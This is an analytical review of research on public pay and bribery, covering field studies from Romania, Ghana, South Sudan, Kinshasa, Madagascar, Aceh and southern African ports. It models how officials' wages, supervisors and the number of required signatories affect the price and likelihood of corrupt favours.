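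An and Kweon (2017) also found a modest effect in a panel of 43 countries. They estimated that the average country outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, would have to raise public pay tenfold to bring corruption down to the OECD level, an increase that a government behind on its wages could not afford.

These comparisons cannot easily separate cause from effect. Corruption can empty the treasury and push wages down, or a government may have chosen to pay a capitulation wage. Many of the studies also measure corruption by asking businesspeople and experts how corrupt they believe a country is, and those beliefs may lag behind events.

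*Money matters* (Cornell and Sundell, 2020) comes closest to addressing officials who can't live on their pay. It uses recent data from around the world on people's experience of corruption to test two ideas. The first is that officials take more bribes when they earn little compared with others in their country. The second is that bribery increases when wages don't cover basic needs, because even officials with no wish to get rich need enough to live on. The study found support for the first idea and weaker support for the second, so it would be rash to assume a known wage below which officials start taking bribes.

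The distribution of pay may matter as well as its level. Demirgüç-Kunt and colleagues used household surveys from a few dozen countries between 2000 and 2019 to compare the earnings of public employees at the 90th and 10th percentiles of pay. On average, higher public pay had no significant effect on corruption. But it was associated with less corruption where employees at the 90th percentile earned less than about five times as much as those at the 10th, and with more corruption where they earned more than six times as much.

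In a simulated doubling of public pay, Albania, where public pay is fairly equal, would improve from 0.74 to 0.52 on an index of perceived corruption that runs from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest). Brazil, where public pay is very unequal, would worsen from 0.65 to 0.88. One explanation the researchers offer is that a proportional rise gives senior officials the most extra money, which helps them move in the same circles as rich businesspeople. Another is that auditors look harder at well-paid officials, in which case more corruption would be detected even if the amount had not changed.

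The simulations extrapolate far beyond the changes in the data. To check that corruption wasn't driving pay, Demirgüç-Kunt and colleagues used changes in the share of private employees with a contract, which should affect public pay without affecting corruption directly. But these changes only weakly predicted one of their two measures of pay. Their sample also contained no collapsed states; the most fragile country was Ecuador, which scored 14 on a scale that runs to 24.

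The study measured differences between wages that people received, so its result may not apply to a government that pays its soldiers and leaves its clerks unpaid, even though few pay structures could be more unequal. A clerk who has had nothing for a year may react quite differently from one on the lowest wage.

The field evidence is divided. Of the 27 studies that Bris and colleagues list by result, ten found less corruption where pay was higher, four found more, nine found no significant relationship and four found that the relationship depended on circumstances. The sorting is debatable, since they list the later version of Van Rijckeghem and Weder's paper as finding no significant relationship, while Demirgüç-Kunt and colleagues describe it as finding a negative one. A count also gives a study based on a 1990s perceptions index the same weight as one based on 45,000 road stops.

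### Why a pay cut is not a pay rise in reverse

Most of this research is about paying officials more. In the formula for the reservation bribe, a pay cut of $100 a month lowers the smallest bribe an official would accept by as much as a $100 raise increases it. Borcan and colleagues note that people often react more strongly to a loss than to an equal gain, so real officials may respond more to a cut than to a raise. They cite an experiment in which teachers marked papers better when they faced a penalty for poor work than when they could earn a bonus for good work, though it measured effort rather than honesty.

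A change in pay may also change what officials feel entitled to. Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang explain the Ghanaian result with a model in which each official has a target income and values money more below that target than above it. They credit the intuition to an Accra taxi driver called Kofi, who told them that the pay rise had made policemen more important people, who now needed the high income that important people receive.

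Suppose an official earns $100 a month, thinks he should be living on $120, and collects the missing $20 in bribes. If the government doubles his pay and he comes to think that a man in his position should live on $240, he needs $40 in bribes. If it instead cuts his pay to $75 and he still expects to live on $120, he needs $45. His bribes roughly double in both cases. (This assumes that he always collects exactly enough to reach his target, which is simpler than the model itself.)

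The model can therefore account for both Ghana and Romania, but it cannot forecast what an official will do unless his target is known. If the policeman's target had stayed at $120, doubling his pay would have ended his bribe-taking, as the fair wage hypothesis predicts. Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang inferred the higher target from the higher bribes.

A pay cut can also make an official more careful, because he then depends more on future bribes from the job (the golden goose effect). Borcan and colleagues raised this possibility, but in Romania the temptation to make up lost income seems to have been stronger.

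Demirgüç-Kunt and colleagues seem too generous in considering the evidence on pay cuts more conclusive than the evidence on pay rises. They cite only the Romanian and Ukrainian studies, and the Ukrainian one compares two groups of employees without following anyone through a cut. That leaves the Romanian study as the only direct test, and it covers one sector over a few weeks. It suggests that cutting pay can increase bribery, but gives no reason to expect that bribery would fall again if the state restored the money or donors provided emergency pay.

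### What carries over to officials who are not paid

None of these studies followed officials whose pay had stopped. The Romanian school staff had not yet lost any money when the exam took place, so the study measured their reaction to the prospect of a smaller wage. Multiplying the Romanian effect by four to get from a 25 per cent cut to a complete one would be meaningless, because an official with no pay has to find another income or live on savings and relatives, while one who has lost a quarter of his wage may be able to get by on spending less.

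An unpaid official won't necessarily turn to bribes for income. Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang cite Gould's 1980 book on Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of Congo, which found that poorly paid officials chose between corruption and a second job depending on how much they could make from corruption where they were posted. If unpaid officials did the same, they would stay at a busy border crossing and gradually leave a quiet one. An assessor would then have to deal with bribery at the busy crossing and absent staff at the quiet one.

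The studies also differ in the kind of bribe they measured, and only collusive bribes let people get around oversight.

| Setting | Difference in pay | What officials sold |
|---|---|---|
| Romania, school exam | Cut of 25%, announced but not yet in force | Marks that students hadn't earned (collusive) |
| Amsterdam, laboratory | Equal to the briber's pay, or higher | A favour at a charity's expense (collusive) |
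| Ghana, road police | Doubled | Passage for lorries with valid papers (extortive) |
| India, customs | Raised in 1997 | Lower tariffs than the law required (collusive) |
| Buenos Aires, hospitals | Existing differences between staff | Acceptance of inflated prices (collusive) |
| Hong Kong, all departments | Differences between departments and over time | Whatever prosecutors discovered (mixed) |

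The Ghanaian study is the strongest evidence against raising pay, but on this view it is the least relevant to whether an inspector would let a prohibited cargo through. The Indian study is more relevant and also discouraging, but it concerns evaded duties. Releasing weapons would be much riskier for the inspector, and none of the studies covered a favour of that kind.

The field studies also did not measure a reservation bribe, the smallest bribe an official would accept. They recorded how often officials took bribes or how much money changed hands, and both depend on how many people offer bribes as well as on what officials would accept. A post where nobody had yet offered a bribe would show no bribery in any of these datasets, even if its staff would have accepted very little.

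The finding most likely to apply to unpaid officials is that pay deters bribery only when officials believe they could lose their jobs for taking bribes. An experiment, evidence from one city's hospitals and 46 years of records from Hong Kong give it some support. At a customs post where staff are unpaid, the date of the last disciplinary case is therefore at least as informative as the date of the last salary payment. If nobody there has lost a job for taking bribes since wages stopped, paying the staff again may change very little.

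## Who sells favours in an office that is not paid

An official who has stopped receiving pay has options besides taking or refusing a bribe, and the person who decides what the office sells may be several ranks above him. Most research on pay and bribery, however, treats each official as deciding alone whether to take a bribe.

An unpaid official can leave, stay away, take other work, extort money from the public, sell favours or carry on working. South Sudan has examples of most of these. USAfrica's *Economic Crisis Deepens in South Sudan Amid Pipeline Rupture and Salary Delays* (2024) reports that some soldiers and civil servants took side jobs or abandoned their posts after the security forces had gone nine months without pay. Education International's *Teacher compensation in South Sudan* (2025) links late and inadequate pay to teachers quitting or missing work. ABC News' *As South Sudan's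 oil revenues dwindle* reports that staff at the country's foreign missions had received no salaries since 2019, and that many were getting by with help from friends and relatives. *We are working for free* (Samuel, 2026) reports that civil servants in Juba were still at work in January 2026 despite months of arrears.

These options can overlap. An inspector may farm in the morning, collect small payments at the office in the afternoon and still hope for his back pay. An assessor who finds the staff at their desks can conclude only that they haven't left their jobs.

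### Why unpaid officials stay

Emmanuelle Veuillet spent 22 months between 2017 and 2022 observing county and state offices in Western Equatoria, South Sudan. She also followed six middle-ranking civil servants, two women and four men, from different departments and grades.

Before the war, even a government cleaner earned about $180 to $200 a month. By April 2017, a director's monthly salary was enough to buy a 20 kg bag of rice and a 10 kg bag of beans, and an administrative officer's was barely enough for 2 kg of rice. Salaries also often arrived months late. Veuillet writes in allAfrica that all the civil servants had to find other income by farming, running small businesses, or renting out or selling property.

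Unpaid officials kept going to the office because the job still gave them things they could not get elsewhere. Aid organisations invited them to workshops that paid a daily allowance or gave them a certificate for their CVs. The job preserved their social position and some sense of normal life, and colleagues formed savings groups. They also hoped to have a paid career in a functioning state one day, and some felt that they were helping to build it. Most had few alternatives, since they had relatively little formal education and the private sector was small. All of this adds to the value of the post, even without a salary.

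Office also gave officials the knowledge and power to do favours, which they used to build networks they could later turn to for goods, services or credit. Veuillet does not call these favours bribes, and many may have been harmless, such as telling a neighbour which form to fill in. But a favour could also be a permit that the neighbour had no right to. No money need change hands at the time, so someone looking for bribes would probably miss such a favour. A shopkeeper who has let the official buy on credit for years may also get one more easily than a stranger with cash.

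The six cases show that these motives exist and how they fit together in a person's life, but not how common bribery is or what share of officials would refuse it. All six officials had stayed, so the study can't compare them with colleagues who left. Veuillet studied ordinary administrators in a region without oil, and customs officers at a busy crossing would have had far more to sell. People also have good reason to hide bribes from a researcher, although this is harder to do over 22 months in and around their offices than in a single interview.

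### The Kinshasa quota

Sánchez de la Sierra, Titeca and colleagues (2024), in *The Real State*, found that the traffic police in Kinshasa, the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, took in five times as much as they collected in fines. Street officers, their commanders and judicial police officers got the extra money by extorting drivers together. An earlier draft with the same title, by Sanchez de la Sierra, Titeca and colleagues (2022), describes the scheme in more detail and gives the amounts in dollars.

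These officials were paid, but poorly. In 2015 a street officer earned $69 a month and a station commander $103. Congolese governments had been short of money for salaries since the late 1970s, but kept hiring officials on the assumption that they would "steal cleverly".

Each morning the commander telephoned the leader of each team of four street officers and told him how many drivers to bring to the station that day. This quota ranged from 4 to 16 and averaged 6.5. In return, the officers could take money from drivers in the street. Most of it came from a customary toll of 50 cents, or $1 for vehicles carrying goods.

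To meet the quota, officers stopped drivers for real or invented offences. They were unarmed, so they often climbed into the car or took the keys. At the station the driver faced one of two judicial police officers, who alone had the power to charge him. The judicial officer named a price for dropping the matter, and the driver bargained over it.

Some drivers then telephoned a *protector*, usually a senior police or army officer, who put pressure on the judicial officer. About 23 per cent of drivers had one. Of the drivers without a protector, 71 per cent ended up paying a bribe, which averaged $24. Among those with one, 58 per cent paid, and the average was $15. Protected drivers were also less likely to pay an official fine. (Drivers with powerful friends may differ in other ways, so the phone call may not explain the whole gap.)

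Interviewees gave several reasons why the commander didn't let his officers collect everything in the street and then take a share. Many private drivers carried no cash. Taxi and bus drivers often worked for vehicle owners who would not believe they had paid a bribe, so the police summoned the owner to the station to negotiate. Other authorities might also arrest a street officer who took large sums in public.

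The draft estimates what an average station brought in each month:

| Source | Monthly amount | Who received it |
|---|---|---|
| Official fines | $2,995 | The treasury |
| Bribes paid at the station | $7,667 | The commander and two judicial officers |
| Bribes paid in the street | $4,451 | The street officers |

The commander and the two judicial officers each made about $2,570 in unofficial income after paying their superiors. That is 25 times the commander's official wage. (The draft gives 37 times, but that matches the ratio to a street officer's wage.) A street officer made about $345, five times his wage.

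### How the researchers measured it

The research team had spent three years getting to know people in and around the agency. From 19 June to 20 July 2015 they worked with 160 people to record what happened in half of one of the city's two traffic battalions.

The judicial officers, with their commanders' permission, filled in a form for each driver who came to the station. Officials from a separate agency, which collects the fines, sat in the same small stations and secretly filled in the same form. Neither group knew that the other was reporting. The stations also kept their own record of bribes so that the commander and judicial officers could divide the money. From late June, the researchers' supervisors used this record to correct the forms.

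Thirty observers from the city's transport division each watched one officer a day from a discreet street corner. They recorded more than 13,000 dealings between officers and drivers. Other researchers moved among the observers to check that they were working. Seven sources helped establish each day's quota.

This is much better evidence than the household budgets and exam marks other researchers have had to rely on. Its main weakness is that the team picked this part of the battalion because they had contacts there, and commanders who let outsiders study their bribes may not be typical.

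### Cutting the quota

To measure the quota's effects, the researchers paid commanders to reduce it. They first estimated how much money each driver brought in, before the commanders knew about the plan and had a reason to exaggerate. Then, early in the morning on randomly chosen days, they told a commander to ask a particular team for no more than half its usual number of drivers, and compensated him for the lost bribes. A commander who took the money but ignored the request could not take part in later research. An auditor from another part of the country checked that the research staff had handed over the payments.

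The commanders made about two-thirds of the agreed cut to the quota. According to the draft, each driver removed from the quota reduced a station's bribe income by about $8, with no significant effect on fines. Street officers did not make up the difference by collecting more themselves, so total bribe income fell. Commanders were therefore using the quota to make money, with no visible benefit to the treasury.

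Traffic improved too. On days when the researchers had asked for a cut, hours with an accident at an intersection fell from 0.81 to 0.26, and hours with a traffic jam fell from 1.47 to 1.12. Officers tried to take fewer drivers to the station, and the time each spent away from the intersection on these trips fell from 49 minutes a day to about 36.

The result for accidents is more convincing than the one for jams. The draft gives simple averages of 1.46 hours of jams without the request and 1.37 with it. This difference is much smaller than the reported effect, so the size of that effect seems to depend on adjustments for the day and the intersection.

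The draft also extrapolates from a partial cut in the quota to its abolition, and concludes that the scheme caused 65 per cent of jams and nearly all accidents. By the same arithmetic, abolishing the quota would prevent about 1.5 hours with accidents a day at an intersection that had only 0.84. The effect must therefore level off at some point, but the experiment can't show where.

The published article is more cautious about jams. The researchers' own summary of it, allAfrica's *Congo-Kinshasa*, calls the estimate suggestive, and several other figures have changed:

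| | 2022 draft | Published version, as summarised in allAfrica |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue compared with fines | About 5 times | 5 times |
| Share of bribe money paid at the station | 63% | 68% |
| Accusations that no third party could check | 56% | 82% |
| Traffic jams due to the quota | 65% | 40% |
| Station records of drivers | 3,345 | 1,255 |
| Hourly observations of traffic | 2,997 | 6,399 |

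The scale of the scheme and the central role of the station hardly changed between versions, so an assessor can rely on them more than on any precise traffic figure.

### Extortion or collusion

Sánchez de la Sierra and colleagues describe the Kinshasa scheme as extortion. Most of the accusations, such as making a dangerous manoeuvre, were impossible to check, and the fine collectors called them "fantasy" infractions. In the experiment, a higher quota mostly brought in more taxi drivers, who were easy to spot and seldom had protectors.

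But an accusation that nobody can check may still be true. The street observers wrote notes on each encounter in their own words, and where the notes allowed a judgement, the researchers classified about twelve accusations as true for every one they classified as false. Many cars in Kinshasa are in poor condition, so officers often had a real fault to find. A driver with a real fault who paid $20 to avoid a $46 fine was buying his way around the rule, even if he resented it.

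The protectors also weakened oversight by giving drivers less reason to follow the traffic code. A driver with a powerful friend could break it at less risk, while a driver without one could obey it and still end up at the station. *Real Governance in Kinshasa*, a University of Antwerp research project by Titeca, Malukisa Nkuku and Moshonas, examines how residents use such connections with the state, called *branchement*, in markets, transport and dealings with the police.

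The Kinshasa study is most useful as evidence of how an office can organise its bribe-taking. It does not show that the same officers would have let a dangerous cargo through, since traffic offences are minor and the bribes were small. It also does not show that customs posts work in the same way, though there is evidence of collusion in Madagascar's customs too.

The data are also more than a decade old, though police bribery in the city has continued. In September 2024, *DRC* (Prince and Chamani, 2024) showed officers on camera demanding a bribe from a taxi driver. In May 2025, Kinshasa's new police commander urged officers to send fines to the city treasury, according to ACP's *Kinshasa* (2025). Neither report covers whether the quota still exists.

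### When the seller is a chain of people

If a buyer reaches an agreement with a junior officer in an office like this, a superior may overrule it. A commander in Kinshasa couldn't dismiss a street officer, but he could withhold the vest the officer needed to work, or send him to an intersection with little traffic, which the police called "sterile". People outside the agency could also intervene. Observers described a street officer who quarrelled with a soldier over the soldier's motorbike. The soldier came back the next day with armed men in a jeep and took the officer away.

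A superior may also take a share of the payment. According to the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, later research by the same researchers found that commanders took 30 per cent of extra income that reached street officers. They did so almost only when the money made some teams of officers better off than others, which suggests that they were trying to prevent conflict between teams as well as enrich themselves. A junior officer who expects to lose that share will ask the buyer for more.

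A superior could also resell the favour. After the buyer has paid a junior officer, the officer's chief might demand his own payment, or take money from a rival to do the opposite. The Kinshasa study did not record such a case, but a commander who can redeploy the officer at any time could do this.

The price of a favour therefore depends heavily on which official sells it. A Kinshasa street officer's total income is about $414 a month, and his commander's is about $2,670. If each could earn $100 a month elsewhere, expects to stay for two more years, has a one-in-ten chance of losing his job over a bribe, and faces no fine, the street officer's reservation bribe, the smallest he would accept, is 24 × 314 ÷ 9, or about $840. The commander's is 24 × 2,570 ÷ 9, or about $6,850. That is eight times as large, although his official wage is only 50% higher.

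That calculation assumes an official who is free to refuse. If his superior wants the favour done, he may lose his job by saying no. Let L be the value of the job to him over the time he expects to keep it, N(w − v) in the earlier formula, and let q be the chance that he is dismissed for refusing. Refusing now costs him qL on average, so his reservation bribe falls to

[p(L + f) − qL] / (1 − p)

For the port inspector in the earlier example, L is $4,800 including his side income, the fine f is $300 and p is one in ten. If there is also a one-in-ten chance that his chief would dismiss him for refusing, his reservation bribe drops from $567 to $33. If the chief can also shield him from punishment, so that p falls, the reservation bribe drops below zero. A valuable post makes an official harder to bribe when his superiors oppose the deal, but when they want it, they can pressure him by threatening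 to dismiss him.

This also complicates the use of disciplinary records, because a recent dismissal doesn't always mean that somebody enforces the rules. One Kinshasa officer said he had lost his position because he couldn't pay a colonel's brother-in-law $500 a week. He had been posted to an intersection where he had no way of raising the money. An assessor should find out what a dismissed official did before treating the case as evidence of honest supervision.

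### An office that only looks idle

The average station asked its teams for 18.6 drivers a day and received 17.6. It kept accounts and divided the proceeds. A visitor to one of these intersections who saw a traffic jam, a missing officer and another arguing with a taxi driver might have missed this organisation and concluded that the police were incapable of doing their job. Sanchez de la Sierra (2025), in *State Fragility*, concludes that the state "actually has capacity", but that the scheme uses it to fund officials' incomes and running costs and undermines some of the service.

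If a border post inspects only one lorry in fifty, the staff may have no fuel or may have gone home to farm. They may also be choosing the lorries most likely to yield a bribe, which an assessor could mistake for a lack of resources. Supplies and wages might restore inspections if resources are the problem, but if the staff are seeking bribes, new fuel could simply help them reach more lorries that will pay. Records of which lorries they stop, and how those cases end, would help to tell the two apart. In Kinshasa, drivers were six times as likely to pay a bribe on the day as to pay a fine.

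### Rented loyalty

In *The Real Politics of the Horn of Africa* (2015), Alex de Waal, who advised African Union mediators in Sudan and South Sudan, gives a broader account of who controls such offices. He describes a "political marketplace" in which rulers pay commanders and local leaders for their loyalty with cash, posts or permission to profit from a territory. The recipients can ask for more, or defect, when their support becomes more valuable or someone else makes a better offer.

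De Waal uses this account to explain South Sudan's civil war. Oil money had bought loyalty until the government shut down oil production in 2012 during a dispute with Sudan. The president could no longer afford to keep rival commanders on his side, and fighting began at the end of 2013. On this view, a government that pays its army before its clerks, as South Sudan did in August 2026, is putting first the people whose disloyalty would be most dangerous.

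If de Waal is right, a gatekeeper's consent may be for sale through his patron, and any agreement lasts only while the patron keeps his position. A permit from one faction's official could become worthless when another faction takes over the crossing. The assessor would need to know who appointed the official and who could replace him, and to check again whenever those people fell out.

The Kinshasa findings partly fit this picture. Most commanders said that senior officials had appointed them through unofficial channels, and 76 per cent made payments to someone higher up. One said that a commander needs an "umbrella", a senior officer who protects him from accusations in return for an envelope of money. But those who made payments gave only about $124 a month on average, a tiny fraction of what a station took in. Either protection was cheap, commanders also paid for it in other ways, or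 they underreported their payments.

De Waal's theory is mainly about politicians and armed men, who can threaten to rebel. A livestock inspector can't do that, and his superiors have little reason to bid for his loyalty. A market in loyalty also doesn't explain why Veuillet's civil servants kept working for a state that had stopped paying them.

### Practical norms

Some anthropologists would object that this makes public offices sound much more mercenary than they are. Jean-Pierre Olivier de Sardan, who has studied public services in West Africa, uses the term *practical norms* for the informal rules officials follow when they depart from the formal ones. An official who ignores the law may still follow firm conventions about how much to ask for, whom to exempt and what never to do.

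Kinshasa had many such conventions. The street toll had a standard price, and stations divided their takings according to a written record. Part of the money paid for the stations' running costs, which the state did not cover. About a fifth of street officers' dealings with drivers were voluntary tips. Cécile Bakindo, a traffic officer whom Africanews interviewed in *DRC* (2022), did not ask drivers for money, but they stopped to give her small banknotes because they liked her.

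Informal payments can also keep a public service running. Kristof Titeca, who co-wrote the Kinshasa study, and Tom De Herdt have described how Congolese schools stayed open largely because parents paid fees while the state paid teachers little or nothing. Stopping every unofficial payment would have closed many of these schools. An assessor who counted the fees only as corruption would have overlooked the teaching they funded.

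But the experiment shows that a service can survive and still suffer from the way it raises money. The quota helped to pay for the police stations, but it also seems to have caused accidents. In Olivier de Sardan's approach, informal rules only have to guide what officials do; they don't have to be good.

De Waal's market account implies that even a dangerous favour should be available at a high enough price. The research on practical norms suggests instead that officials follow shared rules, so a customs office might undervalue cargoes every day at a standard rate and still refuse to release weapons, because colleagues who tolerate undervaluation would report or punish anyone who released weapons. Neither the South Sudanese nor the Kinshasa study tested this. Routine bribery at a post is therefore weak evidence that its staff would sell something much more serious, and an assessor would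 learn more from how colleagues treated the last person who tried to do so.

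## How many officials a permit or a silence requires

Oversight of a cargo, such as a weapons shipment, usually rests with several people, who matter in different ways to anyone trying to buy its release. Some have to agree, so if a permit needs three signatures, any of the three officials can block it. Some can stand in for each other, as when any of four clerks may stamp the same form. Others, such as a guard or a crane operator, may have no power to release the cargo, but the buyer has to take them into account because they can report what they saw.

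The buyer needs the cooperation of every official who must sign, but of only one clerk where several can do the same job. He also needs everyone who knows enough to report him to stay silent. An assessor who has estimated the reservation bribe for one post must therefore also work out how many people each favour involves, which the organisation chart may not show.

### Steering cargo at Madagascar's main port

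The most detailed evidence comes from Toamasina, Madagascar's main port, where about 16 customs inspectors worked in an average year. In *Corruption in Customs*, Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues (2021) used the port's records to look for collusion between inspectors and customs brokers, the licensed agents who handle importers' paperwork.

A broker registers each import declaration in a computer system, which is supposed to assign it to whichever inspector on duty has the least work. The inspector checks the papers, and sometimes the cargo, and decides how much tax is due. Brokers can't predict which inspector they will get. If a broker bribed one of 16 equally busy inspectors, that inspector would handle only about one in 16 of his declarations. To be sure of a friendly inspector every time, he would have to bribe all 16 or find somebody who could interfere with the assignment.

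Such interference can be detected statistically. If declarations are assigned at random, an inspector who handles 6 per cent of the port's declarations in a half-year should also handle about 6 per cent of each broker's, or roughly ten of the 173 that an average broker registered. If she handles 40, chance is unlikely to be the reason. Chalendard and colleagues calculated this excess for every pair of inspector and broker, and used simulations to decide which pairs occurred far more often than random assignment would produce.

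Between January 2015 and November 2017, about 10 per cent of declarations went to an inspector who met the broker suspiciously often. A second method, which accounted for inspectors' working days and the type of goods, gave almost the same figure. The pattern nearly disappeared among imports that were exempt from tax or inspection, where nobody had much reason to choose an inspector.

Declarations from the unusual pairings looked suspicious because they carried higher tax rates and lower declared prices than others, and the inspectors went easier on them. When an inspector's share of a broker's declarations was 10 percentage points above the expected level, she cleared them about four hours faster. She was also 2.8 percentage points less likely to record fraud, compared with an average rate of 8 per cent. The researchers never observed a bribe, and an unusual pairing isn't proof of corruption,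 but they tested several innocent explanations, including familiarity, heavy workloads and inspectors who specialised in certain goods, and none accounted for the results.

They estimate that without the scheme, the affected declarations would have yielded 26 per cent more tax, and the port as a whole 3 per cent more. These figures cover only the collusion that depended on steering, so they leave out any importer who happened to draw a corrupt inspector and paid him on the spot.

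In any half-year, two inspectors accounted for 55 per cent of the losses. According to the World Bank's *Five operational lessons from new research on corruption in customs*, the port's revenue would have been 2 per cent higher if those two alone had not taken part. Other inspectors were also involved, since the pattern of lenient treatment remained after the researchers excluded the three inspectors with the most suspicious declarations. An earlier draft, *Technology (Ab)use and Corruption in Customs* (Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues, 2020), went further, saying that the overwhelming majority of inspectors took part.

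For a single shipment, though, the broker needed only two people: an inspector and someone who could send him the file. The second person usually seems to have worked in the customs IT department. The port manager could also reassign declarations, but he did so in only 6 per cent of cases, and the computer's initial assignments were already skewed. An outside auditor noticed long queues outside the office of the head of IT, who had no obvious reason to receive visitors. An assessor who counted only the officials with legal power over cargo would have missed the IT staff, whose help cut the number of people a broker had to bribe from sixteen to two.

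Performance figures would have misled the assessor too. The most corrupt inspectors collected more tax per declaration than their colleagues because the scheme sent them the most valuable cargoes, which brought in more tax than an ordinary shipment even after the discount.

These inspectors earned about $11,000 a year, 21 times the country's income per head, plus a share of the fines they imposed. But only 6 per cent of inspectors in a national survey said that unethical conduct was punished, so the fear of losing a good job probably didn't restrain many of them. Toamasina is still a useful case because the number of officials a bribe requires could be similar in an office where wages have stopped.

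### What happened when an outsider took over

In response to the early results, Madagascar's customs managers punished some inspectors and suspended the head of IT. On 18 November 2017, they gave the job of assigning declarations to GasyNet, a company that already assessed cargo risk for them. GasyNet used its own software, and the suspicious pairings almost disappeared.

They returned within months. Customs IT staff could no longer choose the inspector, but they still controlled which declarations reached GasyNet, and they held back 7.2 per cent of them. A disproportionate number of these went to inspectors who had worked suspiciously often with the same brokers before the reform. Declarations that reached GasyNet showed no such pattern.

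As far as is known, GasyNet took no part in the corruption. The brokers didn't need to bribe it because their accomplices could bypass it. An additional gatekeeper makes a favour harder to buy only if every case has to pass through him, so an assessor should ask who decides which files he sees. In Toamasina, GasyNet discovered the evasion about a year after the handover, when it compared its daily list of declarations with the customs list of cargoes cleared. The comparison worked because the two organisations kept separate records.

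Chalendard and colleagues acknowledge that their method would miss corruption that involved the whole office. If the port manager had sold favours on behalf of all the inspectors, brokers would have had no reason to prefer one inspector to another, and the assignments would have looked random.

### Separate sellers and a single boss

The economists Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny argued in 1993 that a buyer who must bribe several independent officials will pay more in total than one who can buy everything from the officials' superior. *The Simple Economics of Extortion* (Olken and Barron, 2009) sets out a version of their model.

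Suppose 1,200 importers would each like to bring in a prohibited load. The favour is worth a different amount to each of them, spread evenly between nothing and $1,200. If the total price is P, then 1,200 − P importers will pay it. Now suppose the load needs n signatures, and each official sets his own price p without consulting the others. His income is

p × (1,200 − p − what the others charge)

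He raises his price until a further rise would lose him as much from departing customers as it gains from the rest, which happens when

1,200 − 2p − what the others charge = 0

If all n officials are alike, the others charge (n − 1)p between them, so p = 1,200/(n + 1).

| Who sets the price | Price per signature | Total price | Importers who buy | Officials' total income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One boss, for any number of signatures | – | $600 | 600 | $360,000 |
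| Two independent officials | $400 | $800 | 400 | $320,000 |
| Three independent officials | $300 | $900 | 300 | $270,000 |
| Eight independent officials | $133 | $1,067 | 133 | $142,000 |

Officials who set their bribes independently charge more in total, but earn less, than they would if one boss collected all the money. Each ignores the customers his high price drives away from his colleagues, whereas a boss takes that loss into account.

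Economists often regard the single boss as the lesser evil, because traders pay less and trade more. This is fair for extortive bribes, since the traders were entitled to pass anyway, but the single boss does more harm when bribes are collusive. Each sale in the table lets in a load that the law forbids, and the boss makes four and a half times as many sales as eight independent officials do. An office where officials share bribes through a disciplined chain, as in the Kinshasa police stations, may therefore be more dangerous to oversight than one where each official sells for himself.

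The model leaves out the officials' own risk. The port inspector would accept $567 for a routine favour. If each of the eight officials wanted at least that much, the total would be at least $4,536, and none of these importers would pay that. A boss might get the signatures for less by threatening to dismiss anyone who refused.

The result also reverses if officials can replace each other. In his teaching notes, Olken considers two officials who can each issue the same permit. If they compete on price, they undercut each other until the bribe falls to zero, though real officials would presumably stop at the smallest bribe they would accept. Adding a second official therefore makes a permit harder to buy if both must sign it, but easier if either can issue it alone. A ministry that opened more licensing offices to shorten queues could accidentally make its permits easier to buy.

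### Twenty checkpoints on the road from Aceh

Olken and Barron tested the theory on lorry routes between the Indonesian province of Aceh, at the northern tip of Sumatra, and the city of Medan in neighbouring North Sumatra. Between November 2005 and July 2006, local surveyors rode with drivers on 304 trips and recorded more than 6,000 illegal payments. The surveyors attracted little attention because drivers usually travelled with an assistant. On an average trip, drivers stopped at about 20 checkpoints and typically paid between $0.55 and $1.10 in cash or cigarettes at each. Together with other illegal payments, such as convoy fees, this came to about $40, or 13 per cent of the cost of the trip.

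A peace agreement had just ended a 30-year civil war in Aceh, and the government was withdrawing more than 30,000 soldiers and police from the province. On the route from the town of Meulaboh, the number of checkpoints inside Aceh fell from about 30 to fewer than three. The deployment of forces in North Sumatra did not change, so Olken and Barron could see how officers there responded when drivers had fewer people to pay in Aceh.

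If a single authority had set the price of the whole journey, it would have kept the total the same, so each remaining checkpoint would have charged proportionately more. If officers had set their own prices, they would have raised them by less. If prices were set by custom, they would not have changed.

When the number of checkpoints on the route in North Sumatra fell by 10 per cent, the average payment to officers at each one rose by roughly 5 to 8 per cent. This rules out fixed customary prices, but most of the estimates were too imprecise to show whether officers set their prices independently or a central authority set them.

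A second test compared districts within the same trip. Drivers paid more in total to cross districts with more checkpoints, though the total rose less than proportionally. If each district's commander had controlled the total, it would not have depended on the number of checkpoints. Olken and Barron conclude that officers set prices independently. Their main estimates support this, but an estimate that used only the timing of the troop withdrawals was much less precise.

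Olken and Barron estimate that an 80 per cent cut in checkpoints reduced drivers' payments there by only 51 per cent, because the remaining officers charged more. By the same logic, if half the required officials had left their unpaid posts, a buyer would probably still pay more than half the original total.

Officers near the end of the Meulaboh route also charged about 16 per cent more than those near the start. The study attributes this to bargaining. If a cargo is worth $100 on delivery and each officer can extract a tenth of what the driver still stands to gain, the last officer gets $10. The one before him gets only $9, because the driver knows that he has another $10 to pay. On the other route, from Banda Aceh, prices showed no clear pattern, perhaps because many lorries may have stopped at towns on the way.

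Most of these payments were extortion. Officers took money at 5,387 of the recorded checkpoint stops and mentioned a specific offence at only 21. The study is therefore good evidence on how several officials price their cooperation, but weaker evidence on whether they would let something dangerous through.

Each route had two weigh stations, which were meant to enforce weight limits that protect the roads. Some 84 per cent of lorries were more than 5 per cent over the limit, and 42 per cent were more than 50 per cent over. Attendants ticketed only 3 per cent of the overweight lorries. The other drivers paid bribes, and payments at weigh stations averaged about $9 a trip. A driver might have to pay 20 armed men to reach Medan, but he needed to bribe only two weigh-station crews to get round the weight limit. An assessor who wanted to know how well that limit was protected should have counted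 only those two posts.

### Who can sell at Maputo and Durban

A high bribery rate may likewise reveal little about whether the rule that matters can be broken. Sequeira and Djankov (2014), in *Corruption and firm behavior*, followed 1,300 randomly chosen shipments through the ports of Maputo in Mozambique and Durban in South Africa. Eight clearing agents, who do much the same job as Madagascar's brokers, recorded the bribes they paid. They paid bribes on 53 per cent of shipments in Maputo and about 35 per cent in Durban, and the average bribe was three times larger in Maputo.

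Different people had the opportunity to take bribes at the two ports. In Maputo, clearing agents had to submit documents in person to customs officials, who could see everything about a shipment. An official could understate its value, put it in a lower tariff class or threaten a physical inspection that might take four days. In Durban, the agents filed customs documents online and had little contact with customs staff. Port operators, who moved and guarded the cargo, were best placed to take bribes there. They could accept a late arrival or find a forklift, but often couldn't see the shipment's papers.

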